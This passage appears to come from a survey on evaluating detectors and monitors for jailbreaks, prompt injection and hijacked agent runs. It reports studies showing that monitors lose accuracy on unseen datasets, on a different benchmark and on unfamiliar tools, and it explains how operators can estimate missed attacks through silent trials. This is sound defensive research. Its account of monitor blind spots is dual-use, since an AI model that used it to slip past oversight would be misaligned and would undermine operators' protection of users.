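The drop in a monitor's score from one row to the next varies a lot. For example, Abbasi and colleagues found no clear change in AUROC when they tested their AgentDrift detectors on unseen tasks. They contrast this with MCPShield, an earlier study of agent monitors, in which the AUROC of a detector that used tool names and similar metadata fell from 0.898 to 0.640. In AgentDrift, all the tasks in one subject area use the same tools, so a detector that counts tools still gets similar input from an unseen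 task.

### Leave-one-dataset-out

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation tests on each dataset in turn, using a detector trained on all the others. With K datasets, the evaluator trains K detectors and uses each one to score every prompt in the dataset left out of its training. Ordinary cross-validation also leaves out one part of the data at a time, but it draws each part at random, so the detector has nearly always trained on other prompts from the same datasets as the test prompts.

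In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin used both methods to test linear probes on 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. He pooled the scores of all the left-out prompts to get one AUROC for each method.

| Model that the probe reads | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

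Fomin gives the difference as 8.0 to 16.5 points. Cross-validation ranks Qwen-3.5-2B slightly above Llama, although its probe does much worse on unfamiliar datasets.

Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so a probe can classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from the same Llama activations, and it was right 89% of the time. But accuracy also fell on one dataset with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, from 94.5% to 69.1%, when the probe had not trained on that dataset, so single-class datasets are only part of the explanation.

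The pooled AUROC mixes scores from different probes, one for each left-out dataset, so many of the pairs compare an attack scored by one probe with a benign prompt scored by another. If leaving out a dataset shifts all of a probe's scores up or down, the pooled AUROC can fall even though each probe still ranks prompts well. The probes did rank prompts less well on at least some data, since the AUROC within the six datasets that contain both classes ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. David and Fomin later reported a separate AUROC for each left-out dataset, comparing its attacks with one fixed pool of benign prompts. These results are easier to interpret.

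Thresholds didn't transfer between datasets either. The best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe detected 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench, a similar dataset.

### Whether dataset cues explain the drop

Fomin also looked for the cues behind the drop. He trained a second probe on about 130,000 sparse features, which a separate network extracts from the activations and which are easier to interpret than the activations. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost more than half their weight when he left out some particular dataset. These 14 seem to identify a dataset, but removing them lowered the average AUROC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866.

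The original paper makes a weaker claim about this result than David and Fomin's summary does. It states that other features make up for the missing ones, so it doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop. Whether they do remains open, because a detector with fifty redundant cues barely changes when it loses ten of them, as the example in the previous section showed.

In another experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identify the dataset. The probe's accuracy on unfamiliar data fell by 1.75 points overall, though it should have risen if these directions carried only dataset cues. It rose by 21 points on one dataset of email injections and fell by 34 on a dataset of injections in tool outputs. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help identify attacks too, so it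 is hard to remove dataset cues without also removing information about attacks. Six other standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by at most one point.

Leaving out one dataset isn't always enough to make the test data unfamiliar. When Fomin left out both collections of direct harmful requests at once, the probe caught 45% of those requests, down from 71%. For jailbreaks, the same change lowered the share caught by only one point. So an unseen category of attack can be harder to detect than an unseen dataset, and the order of the rows in the table above is only approximate. Benign prompts also overlapped between collections, and exact duplicates made up 10.5% of the data, so the probe had trained on some prompts in supposedly unseen datasets. Fomin warns that the method will underestimate the drop in real use if the datasets were all built in similar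 ways.

### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

Abbasi and colleagues changed much more at once. They trained detectors on AgentDrift's synthetic sessions and tested them on AgentDojo's recorded runs. The table gives the AUROC in each setting:

| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
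| Logistic regression, behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Recurrent network on tool sequence | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embeddings of each step | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo runs better than chance. At the threshold from its training data, the second regression flagged 22.4% of the benign runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. The word-frequency classifier flagged no runs.

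The last column is a within-target control. A result near 0.5 in the middle column could mean that the features contain no information about hijacking in AgentDojo, or that they do but the detector learned to use them in a way that works only on AgentDrift. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo itself and tested them on tasks they hadn't seen. The detector using step embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.956, so the embeddings do contain enough information and the failure lies in what the detector learned from AgentDrift. The behaviour-only regression scored 0.741, below the standard the researchers had set in advance, and they conclude that its features are weak on AgentDojo as well. The second regression missed the standard by 0.003 and passed it on a slightly different selection of runs.

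A high score in the control doesn't prove that a detector recognises hijacking, since word frequencies can simply pick up AgentDojo's fixed attack strings.

The choice of benign examples also affected the result. Adding 4,987 failed attacks as negatives raised the AUROC of the transferred recurrent network from 0.513 to 0.645. The AgentDrift detectors gave failed attacks lower scores than ordinary runs, so adding many of them increased the AUROC without making the detectors any better at telling hijacked runs from ordinary ones.

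AlignmentCheck, the released monitor from the section on rare attacks, was not trained on either benchmark. Its AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B suggests that the task is feasible and that training on a single benchmark caused much of the trouble. But Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo before releasing it, so 0.930 may be optimistic. The monitor's alerts were also unreliable despite its good ranking on unfamiliar data, since its own decision rule had a precision of only 0.096 at 2% prevalence.

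### Unfamiliar tools

Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, and those 7 account for 7.5% of the tool calls in the test runs. To measure the effect of unfamiliar tools separately from the other differences between the benchmarks, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of some or all of the tools in the AgentDrift test set.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | FPR, all tools known | FPR, no tools known |
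|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

The order of the detectors reverses completely. The two regressions had about equal AUROCs when 48% of the tool calls used a known tool, and the recurrent network lost its lead over the second regression when that share was between 78% and 48%. An operator who replaced about half of an agent's tools could therefore find that the detector with the best test score had become the worst.

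The recurrent network has a special token for unknown tools, but no training session contains one, so the network never learns how to use it. The second regression counts how often each known tool occurs. In a session without known tools, every count is zero, which never occurred in training and happens to push the score towards "attack". The researchers largely fixed the network by replacing a random 20% of the tools in its training data with the unknown token. Its AUROC on sessions with no known tools rose to 0.794, its FPR stayed between 5% and 7%, and it did no worse on familiar tools.

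Thresholds can fail even when a detector has no untrained inputs. The detector based on step embeddings has none, because the embedding model can process any tool name. It ranked sessions well in subject areas missing from its training data, with AUROCs of at least 0.904. But its FPR rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6% in some areas, and its TPR fell to 34.5% in another.

These results come from one pair of benchmarks, with transfer tested in one direction. The benchmarks differ in their tools, generator, attack construction and definition of "hijacked", so we can't tell from the study which of these differences ruined the transfer. There were only 392 benign AgentDojo runs. When the researchers left out one group of AgentDojo applications at a time, the ranking of the two regressions didn't consistently reverse, so the reversal may be less common outside AgentDrift.

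### Synthetic training with independent tests

Detectors trained on synthetic data can work on data from other sources. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake by the model could do serious harm. They trained the probes entirely on text by GPT-4o and tested them on the six outside datasets described in the first section. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, which matches that of fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

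This design avoids the circularity of testing a detector on the same simulation it was trained on. The synthetic data are a guess about what high-stakes conversations look like, and if the guess were bad, the detector would have scored badly on text that other people wrote for other purposes. In the two-feature example, a developer who trained on the wrong simulation could have learned from a few dozen real attacks that the detector was worthless.

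Some links to the training data remain. GPT-4o labelled the test conversations, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. Human annotators agreed with its labels 86.7% of the time and with one another 77.6%, according to a summary of the study by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues. The researchers also chose the type of probe by its results on development data from four of the six sources. The other two sources, on mental health and multilingual attacks, are cleaner tests because they supplied no development data.

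At an FPR of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where false alerts directly affect users, and they recommend the probes as a first filter. The test sets are also half high-stakes and exclude conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, which probably makes them easier than ordinary traffic.

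Adding 32 labelled examples from the target source to the probes' training data raised their mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than that of a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Synthetic data still improved the probes when 256 target examples were available. These higher figures estimate how well a probe would do after the operator had labelled some local data, rather than how well it handles an unfamiliar source. The comparison with the fine-tuned language models is also uneven, because they didn't receive the same extra examples.

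### How much synthetic data a probe needs

The concept of high stakes may transfer unusually easily to data from another source. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared it with two other concepts, whether a reply could harm a person and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training data, in sets of 10 to 590 conversations, and the probes were tested on 14 datasets from other sources.

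Checkervarty compared learning speeds by fitting a curve to each probe's AUROC and finding the "half-gain size", the number of samples that gave half of the eventual improvement. He also trained probes on one kind of conversation, such as medical dialogues, and tested them on the other kinds within the same concept.

| | High stakes | Harmful reply | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, median | 22 | 22 | 164 |
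| Half-gain size, training on the tested kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| AUROC on other kinds, synthetic data | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUROC on other kinds, outside data | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

A probe quickly learns any of the three concepts within one kind of conversation, but the concepts differ in how well that learning transfers to other kinds. A probe trained on a few kinds of high-stakes conversation works on most of the others, while one trained to detect unjustified refusals is poor at detecting replies that contradict a document. A developer can therefore leave some kinds of high-stakes conversation out of the training data with little effect on the probe's performance, but needs examples of nearly every way a reply can fail to follow an instruction.

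Checkervarty suggests estimating this from the synthetic data alone. If there are K kinds and a probe trained on one kind has an AUROC of T on the others, then a mixed set needs about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many samples as a set that contains only the tested kind. With six kinds and T = 0.80, R is 3, while the measured value was about 5. The estimate was within a factor of two for 8 of 13 synthetic cases and 12 of 14 cases with outside data.

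The last two rows of the table show that transfer between kinds looked much better in the synthetic data than in the outside data, for all three concepts. Leaving out one kind of synthetic conversation and testing on it is therefore likely to overestimate how well a probe transfers. As the number of samples grew, probes trained on synthetic examples of the tested kind levelled off at AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.96, while those trained on outside examples of the same kind reached 0.99 to 1.00.

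The developer had some knowledge of the 14 test sets. Half of the main training sets came from detailed instructions that described the kinds of conversation in the tests. With general instructions that gave only the concept and one example, the mean AUROC for instruction-following after 590 samples was 0.71 instead of 0.84. Even then, Checkervarty decided when to stop training by checking the probe on 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations from the same sources as the tests. An operator who knows nothing about the traffic doesn't have such conversations. All the results are AUROCs, so they don't show how many samples a probe needs to work well at a low FPR.

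### Finding the missed attacks in real traffic

None of these four studies tested a monitor on a live service. On live traffic, the alert rate closely approximates the FPR, but calculating the TPR requires knowing how many attacks the monitor missed.

In the earlier example of a million prompts with 100 attacks, the monitor catches 90 and leaves 10 among 989,911 unflagged prompts. If reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged prompts and find no attacks, then by the 3/n rule up to 0.1% of the unflagged prompts, or about 990, could still be attacks. The TPR could then be as low as 90/1,080, or 8%. To show that the TPR is at least 50%, reviewers would have to read about 33,000 unflagged prompts without finding an attack.

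Sampling by score is more efficient, because many missed attacks score just below the threshold. If the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged prompts contain 8 of the 10 missed attacks, reviewers who read a random 10,000 of them will find 1.6 attacks on average, compared with 0.1 if they draw the 10,000 from the whole unflagged pool. Each attack found this way counts as five, since the reviewers read one prompt in five. But this method can't find attacks that the monitor scores very low, so reviewers should also read some prompts chosen another way.

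A second monitor of a different design can supply attacks for estimating the first monitor's TPR. If the second monitor flags 60 confirmed attacks and the first flags 54 of them, the estimate is 54/60, or 90%. The estimate is too high if both monitors tend to miss the same attacks. User complaints and investigations of banned accounts can also supply attacks, with the same risk of overestimating the TPR.

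Staff can also send their own attacks through the service, so nobody has to search the traffic for attacks. If the monitor catches 270 of 300 such attacks, its TPR on them is 90%, give or take 3 points. This figure applies only to the attack families that staff thought to include.

### Labels and privacy

Labelling errors matter far more in real traffic than in a balanced test set. If reviewers mistake one harmless prompt in 1,000 for an attack, they would report about 10 attacks in a random sample of 10,000 unflagged prompts, nearly all of them mistakes. Scaling that up to all the unflagged prompts gives an estimate of about 990 missed attacks, which lowers the estimated TPR from 90% to 8%. A second person therefore has to check every apparent attack in the unflagged sample. Reviewers also shouldn't see the monitor's scores, because knowing that it flagged a prompt could influence their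 judgement. Mixing flagged and unflagged prompts in one queue helps hide which ones were flagged.

Privacy restricts who can read the prompts and how long the operator can keep them. Removing names and numbers before review protects users, but the monitor should score the original text first because its score may depend on those details. The operator can then delete the text and keep only the score, which is enough to calculate the alert rate at any threshold. If some customers don't allow anyone to store or read their prompts, the labelled sample includes only the other customers, and companies that handle medical or legal material may be missing from it. Outside researchers usually can't check the results, because the operator can't share the data.

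### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the monitor runs on live traffic and logs its scores and alerts, but nobody acts on them, so false alerts don't affect users. The record is also easier to interpret than one from an active monitor, because a user whose prompt is blocked may rephrase it several times, which adds several attacks to the record instead of one. The operator should fix the threshold before the trial starts. If that threshold is wrong, the operator can use the logged scores to see what other thresholds would have done, but needs to test any new threshold chosen this way on new traffic.

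Adjusting the threshold to get the expected alert rate requires no labels, but it can't fix a poor ranking. Abbasi and colleagues tried it with 200 unlabelled sessions from subject areas that were missing from the training data. The second regression's FPR fell from 50–72% to 22–31%, but the recurrent network's TPR dropped to 12–27%.

Existing defences have to stay on during the trial, because the new monitor isn't protecting anyone. It should score prompts before those defences remove any, or the only attacks it receives will be the ones they missed. The operator also needs to decide in advance what reviewers should do if they find a serious attack, since ignoring it would be hard to justify. Attackers have no reason to adapt to a monitor that never reacts, so its TPR may fall below the figure from a silent trial once its alerts have consequences.
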